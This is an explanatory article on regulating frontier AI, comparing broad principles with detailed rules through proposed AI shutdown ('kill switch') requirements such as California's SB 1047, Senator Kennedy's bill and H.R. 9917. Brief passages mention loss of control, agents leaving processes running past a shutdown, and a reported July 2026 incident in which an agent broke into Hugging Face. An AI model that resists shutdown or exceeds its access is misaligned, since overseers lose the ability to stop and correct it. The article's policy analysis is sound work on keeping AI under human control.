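# Broad safety principles, such as mandatory AI shutdown mechanisms, compared with detailed rules

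## What is the difference between a broad safety principle and a detailed rule?

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, a broad principle is a legal requirement that states a goal or a capability and lets those who must comply decide how to meet it. A detailed rule is a legal requirement that specifies in advance exactly what they must do, measure or report. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate the most capable AI systems, gives an example of each. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a broad principle. A requirement to evaluate every such system for dangerous capabilities by following a specific written protocol is a detailed rule.

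A much-discussed recent case is the shutdown requirement, a duty to keep the ability to stop an AI system. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch" mandate. In early December 2026, the main US versions were still bills or recommendations. The requirement looks like a broad principle because it can be stated in one line, but it is also concrete enough that an official could ask a company to demonstrate it.

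### What there is to shut down

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines an AI agent as an AI system that can use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or handing tasks to other agents.

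A developer can shut down a model on its own machines by stopping all inference, because weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. Anyone else with a copy of the weights could still run the model. Shutdown matters more for agents because they act on their own. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, they can run computer code, carry out financial transactions and interact with critical systems. Most shutdown proposals respond to the fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

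### Who fills in the details, and when

Road traffic is the usual textbook example. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, or it can require people to drive at a reasonable speed. A driver can follow the numerical limit by looking at the speedometer, and the police can enforce it with a speed camera. To drive at a reasonable speed, the driver has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres, and can still get it wrong. Montana once required daytime driving to be "reasonable and prudent". Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) point out in *Catalogs* that drivers lose out under such a law because a court or an agency decides what it means for particular conduct only after the fact.

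In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards (the lawyers' word for broad principles) only by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A speed law with one limit for everybody and a speed law with forty limits, for lorries, for fog, for school zones, are both rules, because drivers can look up the limit before setting out. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a law is a rule. "Stop all inference within fifteen minutes" is short, yet its content is fixed. A fifty-page statute could list twenty factors for a judge to balance after an accident, and the developer would still not know in advance whether it was complying.

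Schuett and colleagues place the decision about what a principle requires somewhat earlier. On their account, regulated companies give a principle its content when they interpret it and choose what to do, and regulators then check whether that conduct is consistent with the principle. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company acts on its own interpretation and an agency or court judges it later. Broad principles are uncomfortable for companies because they must wait to learn whether their interpretation was right. Others are uncomfortable with letting companies make the first interpretation.

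Lawyers call a broad principle a "standard", but engineers use the word for almost the opposite, a technical document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that can specify details down to individual measurements. Using "broad principle" for the first and "technical standard" for the second helps avoid confusion.

### One requirement at four levels of detail

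Broad principles and detailed rules are the two ends of a scale, and most real requirements lie somewhere between them. Schuett and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to place a whole body of law at one point on the scale, since each requirement has its own position. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It also requires the developers of those models to assess and mitigate that risk, which is much more open-ended.

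The table shows one concern, that people should be able to stop an AI system, at four levels of detail. The wording and the fifteen-minute figure are invented for illustration.

| Requirement | Who supplies the detail, and when | Who decides whether the developer complied, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control. | The developer, while it builds and runs the system | A court or an agency, most often after something has gone wrong |
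| The developer must be able to shut the system down promptly. | The legislature names the capability in advance; the developer chooses the design | An agency or a court, at an inspection or after an incident |
| The developer must stop all inference within fifteen minutes of an order, and must test this every quarter. | An agency, in a regulation, before the duty takes effect | An inspector, who compares the test records with the number |
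| The developer must follow a named shutdown protocol and pass its named test. | A standards body, in a document that a legislature or agency then adopts | A tester or auditor, possibly before the system goes into service |

The duty to keep AI "under human control" leaves open almost every question about how to comply. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting that behaviour as well as halting the system. A developer could plausibly claim to keep control by having a person approve each important action, monitoring the system's outputs, or limiting which tools it can reach. The legislature has not chosen among these methods, so if an accident followed, a judge would have to choose, already knowing about the accident.

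A law that requires a developer to be "able to shut the system down promptly" makes that ability mandatory, whatever else the developer does to keep control. The developer still decides how to do it, whether by sending a software command to every running copy, cutting off the servers or combining methods. The wording is still open to dispute, because "promptly" could mean within seconds or within a working day, and "the system" could mean the model alone or also the products and agents that other companies have built on it. An agency might settle both points in published guidance. If it does not, both will remain unclear until the first dispute.

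The fifteen-minute version closes most of these gaps. It specifies what has to stop (all inference), how fast, and how often the developer must prove it can do this. An engineer at the company can check whether it complies, and an inspector should reach the same answer. Agencies usually set numbers like these, because requirements become more specific at each step down what Schuett and colleagues call the hierarchy of law, from legislation through agency regulation to voluntary standards. The developer can still choose how to meet the deadline, whether with software or by unplugging machines.

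A technical specification, the most detailed kind of rule, takes away that freedom too by fixing the design, the test protocol or the numerical limit. It might set out who can send the stop command, how the servers check that the command is genuine, in what order they halt, and what the tester measures. Private organisations such as ISO often write these specifications, though state bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write technical standards as well.

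Technical standards are voluntary, but they gain legal weight when a law refers to them. Under the EU's "presumption of conformity", authorities presume that a company complying with a standard from one of the EU's appointed standards bodies also complies with the law behind it. In practice, a committee of technical experts then decides much of what counts as compliance, well before any system goes into service. Who sits on the committee therefore matters a good deal, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators may hesitate to hand over important details where industry interests dominate the standards body and its process is opaque.

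A government can combine rows of the table by putting the capability in a statute, the number in a regulation and the protocol in a technical standard. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, has a similar layered structure. It would have the Department of Homeland Security turn a short list of shutdown capabilities into binding rules and publish accompanying voluntary standards.

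### Where the shutdown requirement sits

A shutdown requirement usually fits the second row of the table, because it specifies a capability but not a design. The "kill switch" proposed in the House bill, for example, is a duty on the largest developers to build and preserve the technical ability to disable their own models. Anadolu Agency notes that it is not a single button in a government building.

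A shutdown requirement is much more specific than "be safe". Someone with the right authority can ask a company to demonstrate that it can turn a model off, but not that the model is safe, because safety is the absence of many different harms, some of which no one has thought of yet. The shutdown demonstration may be less informative than it looks, since stopping a cooperative system in a drill is easier than stopping a system in an emergency, but it at least gives observers something to watch. The requirement is also much broader than a technical specification, because two developers with quite different shutdown mechanisms could both satisfy it, and a developer could replace its mechanism every six months without anyone amending the law.

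### Requirements on design, outcomes and management

Requirements can be sorted by how detailed they are or by which part of a company's activity they govern. The literature describes three main kinds based on the activity governed, each with an ordinary counterpart outside AI.

A design requirement specifies the equipment or design a company must use. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an expert report on safety regulation in high-hazard industries such as pipelines, gives the example of a duty to install a particular type of valve. An outcome requirement specifies a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. For example, an electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance, however the manufacturer insulates it. A management requirement specifies how a company must be run. The example in The Regulatory Review's *A System for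 Effective Rule Design* is a food processor that must assess the food safety risks in its own operations and plan how to reduce them. The AI equivalent is a duty to write and follow a safety framework, a developer's own published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management requirements should be the backbone of AI regulation. Under these requirements, a company identifies its risks, adopts procedures against them, documents what it changes and keeps its plan up to date, and auditors may check all of this. They think regulators could still issue firmer commands on particular points, such as requiring a chatbot to give information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

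Outcome requirements can be detailed or broad. A cap on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions sets a number that an instrument can check, while the duty in US workplace law to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards is very broad. The National Academies therefore also distinguish between commands aimed at one contributor to a problem and commands aimed at the whole problem. US vehicle safety law consists mostly of commands aimed at single contributors, with hundreds of federal standards on matters such as lighting, braking and stability. Fuel economy law addresses a whole problem by requiring each carmaker to reach an average across its fleet, and the carmaker can choose how to do so, such as with lighter bodies or smaller engines.

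A shutdown requirement, like one for brakes, specifies an outcome for a single safeguard. The closest example in the National Academies' list is a duty to demonstrate that everyone can be evacuated from a building in a designated time. The fire authority can check this by timing a drill, without telling the architect where to put the stairs. "The developer must be able to shut the system down promptly" is a similar duty but sets no specific time, and adding the fifteen minutes would set one.

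The phrase "kill switch" tends to hide how narrow a shutdown requirement is, even though it leaves developers free to choose the method. A developer could have an excellent shutdown mechanism and still release a model that helps people build weapons, just as a building can pass its fire drill and still be a firetrap. The mechanism does nothing until somebody notices the harm and decides to use it. The requirement also doesn't cover most of the other things a government might want from a frontier developer, such as testing before release or protecting model weights against theft.

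Labels in this field are unreliable, so the duty itself is a better guide. The National Academies note that some professionals use "performance-based regulation" for outcome tests and others use it for management duties. Schuett and colleagues count car crash testing as an example of principle-based regulation, since manufacturers must meet safety objectives but can choose how, while the National Academies class US vehicle standards as narrowly targeted. Both are right, because a duty to protect passengers in a crash is less specific than a required grade of steel but more specific than "make safe cars".

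The same ambiguity came up in the US Senate in September 2026. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill that, as he described it, basically requires any advanced AI model on sale in the United States to have a kill switch. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could mean more delay. A detailed rule would have answered Paul's question about doctors, but someone would have had to settle that question and many like it before the law could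 take effect. Kennedy was betting that a one-sentence requirement was good enough to start with and that the details could follow.

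## When is a broad principle better than a detailed rule?

Kennedy's bet was partly about costs, and Kaplow's 1992 analysis helps show when it would succeed. A rule costs a lot to write, because lawmakers have to find out in advance what people should do in each situation. A principle costs little to write but a lot to apply, because every company, and later an inspector or a judge, has to work out what it means in each case. Which one costs less overall depends largely on how often people will have to apply it.

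### Counting the costs

The comparison comes down to an inequality. Write D for the cost of drafting, c for the cost of applying the law once, and N for the number of applications. The rule is cheaper when

D(rule) − D(principle) < N × [c(principle) − c(rule)]

The left side is the extra cost of drafting the rule, and the right side is everything the rule saves later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed shutdown rule costs 12 units to write and 0.1 units per application, while a broad shutdown principle costs 2 units to write and 0.5 units per application. The rule costs 10 units more to write but saves 0.4 units per application, so it breaks even after 25 applications.

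| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 25 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 17 | 27 |

A rule applied five times a year has to stay valid for five years, or 25 applications, to be worth writing. In a field that changes every two years, it will be applied only ten times before someone has to rewrite it, so the principle is clearly better.

Revising a rule can cost less than writing one from scratch, though. Over ten years, the principle costs 27 units, while a rule updated every two years costs 17 units plus the cost of four revisions. The rule is therefore cheaper if each revision costs less than 2.5 units. In the same field, a rule can be practical for an agency that can change one number by a quick notice but too costly for a legislature that needs a full vote.

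Politics, like technology, can shorten a rule's useful life. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Biden administration's executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, leaving little time for the rule's benefits to justify the work of drafting it.

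The result also depends heavily on what counts as an application. Five a year is a reasonable guess for formal inspections of a handful of companies, but Kaplow's analysis also includes the effort people make to learn the law before they act. If six developers each check four new releases a year against the requirement, that makes 24 applications a year, and the rule breaks even in just over a year. So the small number of frontier developers favours a principle, but their frequent system changes favour a rule.

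Principles also become easier to apply with use. Once an agency has decided that a forty-minute shutdown is not "prompt", other developers can look up the decision, and that part of the principle then works like a detailed rule.

The inequality leaves out the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Writing a regulation might cost a few million dollars, while a failure to stop a dangerous AI system could cost vastly more. The choice between a principle and a rule should therefore depend mainly on which gets developers to behave better. Kaplow gives a reason to favour rules, which is that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. If a court interprets a principle only after a developer has acted, it can punish the developer but is too late to guide that conduct. This is a particular problem for a shutdown requirement, because the first serious dispute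 over the word "promptly" might come after a system has failed to stop.

A detailed rule guides people well only if whoever wrote it knew what to prescribe. If an agency writes a poor shutdown method into a regulation, AI developers will promptly and uniformly adopt that method.

### Certainty in a changing field

People usually defend rules by saying they provide certainty. In *Making tax law more certain*, John Braithwaite (2003), an Australian scholar of regulation, agrees that they do in simple, stable fields, but he thinks complex, fast-changing ones need a different design. He uses tax as his example, a good one because taxpayers can hire clever people to find transactions that fit the words of a rule but defeat its purpose.

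In his proposal, the legislature enacts a few binding, overarching principles, including a general principle against tax avoidance. It then adds perhaps a dozen sets of specific rules for the most common kinds of transaction, each with an explanation that the rules are written this way to honour the principles. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle prevails. The rules serve as examples of how the principles apply, so an ordinary taxpayer with an ordinary transaction can still follow them and be fairly confident.

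A shutdown law on this model would impose a binding duty to be able to stop the system. It would also give worked examples for common arrangements, such as a model running in the developer's own data centres or on a cloud company's machines, or an agent that a customer has built into its own software. The example for the first arrangement might set a fifteen-minute limit for shutdown. A developer that met this limit while copies of the model kept running elsewhere would still be in breach of the duty, even though it had followed the example.

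Judges could undo this design by going back to their old habit of putting rules first. *Making tax law more certain* discusses what to do when that happens, and how to build a shared sense of the principles among judges, practitioners and the public. Tax lawyers have had generations to develop such an understanding, but very few judges have ever had to decide whether somebody had adequate control of an AI agent.

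### Do vague requirements make enforcement arbitrary?

John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States and found that inspectors agreed with each other more often about vague rules than precise ones, contrary to what one would expect.

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes after negotiating them with state governments, the industry, unions, professionals and consumer groups. One required a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics called them "motherhood statements". The two researchers agreed at the time, and were rather embarrassed by the standards when they talked to American regulators.

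They then tested the standards in a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home alone while the government's team of two or three inspectors was there. The nurse and the team rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" without conferring. Their total scores for the homes correlated at 0.93 before they met to discuss their differences and at 0.96 afterwards. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of cases before meeting.

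American inspectors had far more detailed instructions. Most of them were checking over a thousand federal and state regulations, which had multiplied because everyone involved kept asking for vague standards to be tightened. In one study of 20 homes, state and federal teams agreed on 8 per cent of the 437 deficiencies they cited, though their visits were about a month apart on average. Teams that visited 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time agreed on 58 per cent. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arriving a day later repeated 25 per cent of the first team's citations and found twice as many deficiencies overall.

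Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. No American inspector could keep a thousand regulations in mind, so inspectors formed an overall impression of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. One problem could produce one, two or three citations, depending on how hard they searched. On one visit, the food problems looked so serious that the team wanted a dietician to return two weeks later to deal with them, so it marked every dietary standard as "met". Legislators had added rules to limit the inspectors' discretion, but the extra rules gave inspectors more choice about what to cite.

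The numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The 0.93 is a correlation between total scores, while the American percentages measure overlap between individual citations, which is a stricter test. The American samples were also small. The Australian study compared inspectors only within the same state, and its researchers thought that inspectors from different states would disagree more.

The Australians also had a shared understanding of the standards, which would be hard to copy quickly. Ninety-three per cent of the directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Most adults can sensibly judge whether a room feels like a home, but few could judge whether a shutdown mechanism would work on a frontier model in an emergency. For AI, the study is better evidence against having many rules than against having precise ones. Inspectors could probably enforce a single fifteen-minute limit consistently,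 but would struggle with eight hundred shutdown rules.

### The regulator a principle needs

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines the best-known experiment with broad principles, by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator at the time. The FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses required firms, for example, to act with integrity and use reasonable care. The FSA gave four reasons for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the misselling of financial products, and they quickly became outdated. Senior managers and small firms found principles easier to understand. A large volume of rules also drew firms' attention to the letter of the law instead of its purpose.

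Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thinks such benefits are real but conditional. The regulator has to communicate its goals clearly and enforce them predictably, firms have to care about more than minimal compliance, and the two sides have to work closely and trust each other. She adds that the United States would also need to restrain its culture of litigation, since US courts play a much larger part in enforcement than British courts did under the FSA.

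Several of what she calls paradoxes arise when these conditions are weak. A principle lets a firm find new ways to comply, but a firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept may copy other firms instead. The regulator may use its own flexibility timidly if politicians don't support tough enforcement. Principles also depend on a firm's compliance department, which can be one of its less developed parts. Most importantly, working with principles can build trust between firms and regulators, but the system doesn't work at all without a good deal of trust.

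That last condition is a serious problem for AI. Part of the reason for a shutdown requirement is the fear that a developer will not voluntarily stop a profitable system. A law that relies on the same developer to interpret "promptly" in good faith is weak unless somebody checks.

In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford argues that principles are risky without an effective regulatory presence behind them, but that a rush to more detailed rules would be the wrong response. Black thinks that principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and that principles are also needed to stop people exploiting gaps in the rules. After the FSA's shift towards principles, its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

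### Beginning with principles and tightening later

Schuett and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to frontier AI, replacing much of the missing trust with oversight. Their framework covers how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. Precise rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator is unsure which behaviour would best serve its goal, but they cost more to enforce. The right level of detail for a requirement can change over time as the balance between these factors shifts.

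They take nine safety practices through the framework:

- responsible capability scaling, which means tying stronger safety measures to more capable models
- evaluating models and having people attack them to find flaws (red-teaming)
- reporting on models and sharing information
- security controls, including protection of model weights
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
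- prioritising research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling and auditing training data

One level of detail would not suit all nine practices. Software companies have long published contact points for people who find security flaws, so a regulator could write a fairly exact rule about that today. An exact rule about research priorities would require the regulator to know in advance which research will matter. A shutdown requirement is not listed as a separate practice, but some parts of it suit an exact rule and others don't. Engineers know very well how to stop a group of servers, but they know much less about how to stop an agent that has already handed work to other systems.

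For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, though they say some requirements could already be rules. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their capacity to regulate. They expect the approach to become more rule-based over time.

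The three recommendations depend on one another. If a legislature adopted only the broad principle, developers would interpret their own duty, and nobody would be competent to disagree. The approach is also supposed to inform later rules, because regulators can watch many developers try different methods, learn which ones work, and then write those into rules. If no one is watching closely, the principle may stay vague for years.

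### Does the advice still hold?

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions and say a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if those are wrong. The table shows how well each assumption fits a shutdown requirement in late 2026.

| Assumption | How well it fits a shutdown requirement |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change rapidly. | It fits loss of control well. It fits ordinary failures, such as a faulty update, less well. |
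| Many safety practices are still nascent. | It fits agents that work across several companies' systems. Stopping inference on the developer's own machines is more familiar engineering. |
| Developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices. | It mostly fits, since they know how their systems run, though cloud companies control many of the machines. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | It fits closely. A shutdown costs the developer revenue and customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people. |
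| Regulators have limited expertise and information. | It fits the design of a mechanism. Timing a drill takes much less expertise. |
| Regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at setting detailed rules. | It fits the choice of mechanism. An agency could set a time limit once it had seen enough drills. |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. | It fits the largest companies. It would not fit the makers of medical software if the law reached them, as Senator Paul feared. |

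On this reading, the advice mostly holds, but less of the shutdown duty needs to stay broad than the general recommendation might suggest. Developers now replace their models more quickly, which strengthens the case for principles because a rule about any particular design will soon be obsolete. But they also sell agents that act with little human oversight. This makes it harder to wait for people to work out what a principle requires, because an agent can do damage before anyone has had a chance to argue about what its developer should have built.

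It is sensible to keep the duty broad and set early rules for the parts that can already be tested. A government could require developers to be able to stop their systems and let them choose the mechanism, but still set a date for the first drill and list the facts they must report from it. Schuett and colleagues leave room for this approach by accepting some early rules. It also reduces the risk that the detailed rules are never written. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to follow as knowledge grows, but if capabilities keep changing every few months, officials may always have a defensible reason to wait another year.

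The least reliable assumption is that regulators can judge safety practices they could not have invented. Judging a practice is easier than inventing one, but a regulator that sees only the developer's description of a shutdown mechanism will learn little about whether it works. The advice therefore depends on officials having access to systems and enough technical staff, as well as a principle to enforce. With good access and enough staff, officials could eventually write good rules themselves, which is why the recommendation changes over time.

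### Uncertainty, box-ticking and evasion

Published guidance and worked examples can answer most of developers' objection that they can't comply with a law whose meaning they will learn only later, and large companies can bear the remaining uncertainty. Developers may also be more cautious than the law requires, which Black describes as a drawback because it suppresses innovation. The public loses very little if uncertainty leads a company to build a shutdown switch that works in two minutes when ten would have satisfied the agency, but it would lose more if developers stopped useful services at every doubtful alarm. Robert Breedon, of the law firm Gowling WLG, also points out that poorly designed principles can create uncertainty or inconsistency that feeds pressure for deregulation.

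Broad principles can lead to box-ticking, although that objection is usually made against detailed rules. A company can complete every item on a list without thinking about safety, and principles are supposed to make it think. But a developer could respond to a shutdown principle by writing a forty-page policy, appointing a committee to review it annually, and paying an auditor to confirm that the committee met. A regulator would learn much more from an unannounced shutdown drill. The regulator should vary the date and scenario, because a developer that knows them in advance can treat the drill as a formality.

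A company can evade a detailed rule by finding conduct that technically falls outside its wording, which Black calls "creative compliance". Under a broad principle, it can instead adopt a convenient interpretation, such as reading "the system" to mean only its own chatbot, and defend it with good lawyers. A binding principle with illustrative rules under it makes both kinds of evasion harder, because the rules narrow the honest disagreements and the principle covers the gaps. It won't stop a company that is willing to litigate for years, and such a company would have plenty of opportunity to do so in the United States.

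### When a rule stops serving its purpose

Most detailed rules use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about, as a speed limit does for safe driving. Governance misspecification happens when the proxy in a legal rule doesn't track the rule's purpose, or stops doing so. The term comes by analogy from AI research, where designers can misspecify a system's objective by rewarding it for something measurable that differs from what they want.

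Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule, "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", shows how this could happen. In that technique, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model on their judgments. A legislator might have used the method as a proxy for safe behaviour because the best-behaved models of the day had gone through this training. But a developer that switched to a safer technique, perhaps one in which another AI system does the rating, would be breaking the law. Another developer could comply while rewarding the model for harmful answers.

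A detailed rule can fail because its drafters carelessly chose a bad measure. Even a good measure can fail when technology changes, and companies may speed up the failure by optimising for the measure. For example, a threshold based on the computing power used in training could become unreliable because a smaller model may become just as dangerous.

The fifteen-minute shutdown rule from the earlier table uses the end of inference as a proxy for the end of danger. That works well for a chatbot, which does nothing once its servers stop, but less well for an agent that has already scheduled payments, changed a company's settings or started ordinary programs on other machines. The developer could pass every quarterly test and leave those processes running. Fifteen minutes may also be reasonable for one generation of systems and far too slow for the next. And if a hospital depends on the model,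 stopping all inference at once might itself be dangerous.

The broader duty to be able to "shut the system down promptly" is less brittle. An agency can interpret "the system" to include what an AI agent has set in motion, and it can interpret "promptly" to mean less time as systems get faster. However, a requirement to have a switch is still a proxy for human control. If officials treat the switch as proof of control, they may overlook developers that could stop their models but would not notice in time that they should. A duty to keep AI "under human control" avoids that mistake, but it is too vague to test. Any duty specific enough to check therefore carries some risk of requiring the wrong thing.

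Senator Paul's question about prescription software concerns a shutdown duty that covers the wrong systems. If Congress defined "advanced AI" by a proxy that also included a hospital's drug-checking program, the duty would apply to software that no one was worried about. A narrow definition could miss a dangerous agent built from several smaller models, none of which met it.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by putting the rule's purpose into the binding text and letting an agency revise the numbers without a new statute. They could also require each developer to report, after every shutdown drill, anything still running when the timer stopped. If that list grew, it would be an early sign that stopping inference was no longer enough to remove the danger.

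## What do existing and proposed shutdown requirements say?

The wording of a shutdown requirement determines whether it would cover Senator Paul's prescription software, and drafters have so far worded these requirements very differently. The most important differences are who must comply, what they must be able to stop, and how much the drafters leave for others to decide.

### Origins

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a short list of AI rules to a US Senate subcommittee. One would require a kill switch that must be activated if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Most later proposals are weaker because they require companies to have a switch but let the company or an official decide whether to use it. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, one of the two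 situations Russell described.

California came closest to enacting a shutdown duty, with State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, so long as the developer controlled them. The developer also had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would do this, and to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

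Because the duty began before training, it applied even to models that the developer never released. An amendment later limited the duty to models under the developer's control, after open-source developers objected that nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, so a shutdown didn't depend entirely on the developer's cooperation.

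Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticised the threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as expensive ones and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. The frontier AI law he signed a year later, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections among his federal proposals, but no shutdown requirement.

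### Senator Kennedy's one-sentence mandate

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is the broadest of the federal proposals, at least as he describes it. It would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Its key terms need interpreting. Kennedy gave no numerical threshold for "advanced", and "sell" would cover a foreign developer with American customers but perhaps not a company that gives its model away or uses it only in-house.

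It is also unclear what the switch has to stop. Kennedy spoke of a model, while The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own 'Kill Switch'* describes mechanisms for labs to slow down or halt their own agents. Halting one agent might interrupt a single customer's task, but halting the underlying model would cut off everyone who uses it, including people whose agents were behaving properly.

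Kennedy said the companies that own the models, not any government, should control the kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). So each company would choose the mechanism and decide when to use it, and a developer that built an effective switch but never intended to use it would apparently comply.

Paul blocked the bill on 16 September 2026 with his question about doctors and prescription software. The literal answer is no, because doctors don't sell AI models. The answer is less clear for the company that sells them the software, which might be selling an advanced model or an ordinary program that sends questions to another company's advanced model. Kennedy's summary doesn't distinguish between the two.

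Kennedy rejected Paul's proposed study. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*, he defended the bill as imperfect but necessary because lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". Defining "advanced" would have addressed much of Paul's objection without a study, and two House members had already included a definition in a bill in July.

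The attempt had little chance anyway. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators from both parties expected no AI bill to advance, even though the heads of several AI companies were asking for regulation. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment". Kennedy's bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from advancing quickly that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

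### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The House bill, H.R. 9917, is far more specific. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the US House of Representatives text, companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a risk
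- shut the system down

A company that sells access to its models can probably do most of this already, since it needs some way to cut off customers who don't pay. The duty mainly prevents such a company from losing that ability later, for example by letting its models run in places it can't reach.

The bill lists both shutting down and stopping inference, so shutting down must mean something more. The bill doesn't define "shutting down", but it defines an AI system to include software and hardware that operate autonomously by using AI, so the program that runs an agent would count along with the model. An ordinary script that the agent had left running on another machine probably would not count, because the script no longer uses AI. On that reading, the scheduled payments and stray processes that would continue under a fifteen-minute inference rule could continue under this duty too.

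The power to suspend accounts is wider than the bill's title suggests. It covers users who might break the law or merely the company's terms of service, and the Secretary can identify those users. The clause only requires companies to be able to suspend these accounts, and an official would need a separate emergency order to force a suspension. Still, companies would be building a tool that can cut off individual customers chosen by the government, which may concern civil liberties groups more than the full shutdown mechanism.

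The bill sets no time limit for any of the four actions, while SB 1047 at least used the word "promptly". The bill also doesn't require drills, other tests or monitoring. A company must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so one that monitors its systems poorly may have nothing to report. FOX 13 Seattle reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wanted continuous automated monitoring. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's current chief executive, has endorsed human-controlled switches for agents, which is compatible with Gates's position.

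Descriptions of the bill tend to make it sound stronger than it is. Ted Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), lists the ability to "throttle" a system, meaning to slow it down, among the things developers would have to maintain. In the bill, throttling appears only in a list of measures that the Secretary must consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the text has no such clause. Its penalties are for violating the bill's own requirements.

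### Who would have to comply

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Using the market price is sensible, because a developer with its own data centres can't avoid the bill by reporting a low internal cost. But the amount of computing power needed to reach the threshold changes with the price. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price falls to $1, a developer can use almost 100 million chip-hours without being covered, so a model as powerful as one covered last year could fall outside the bill this year.

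A company must also operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

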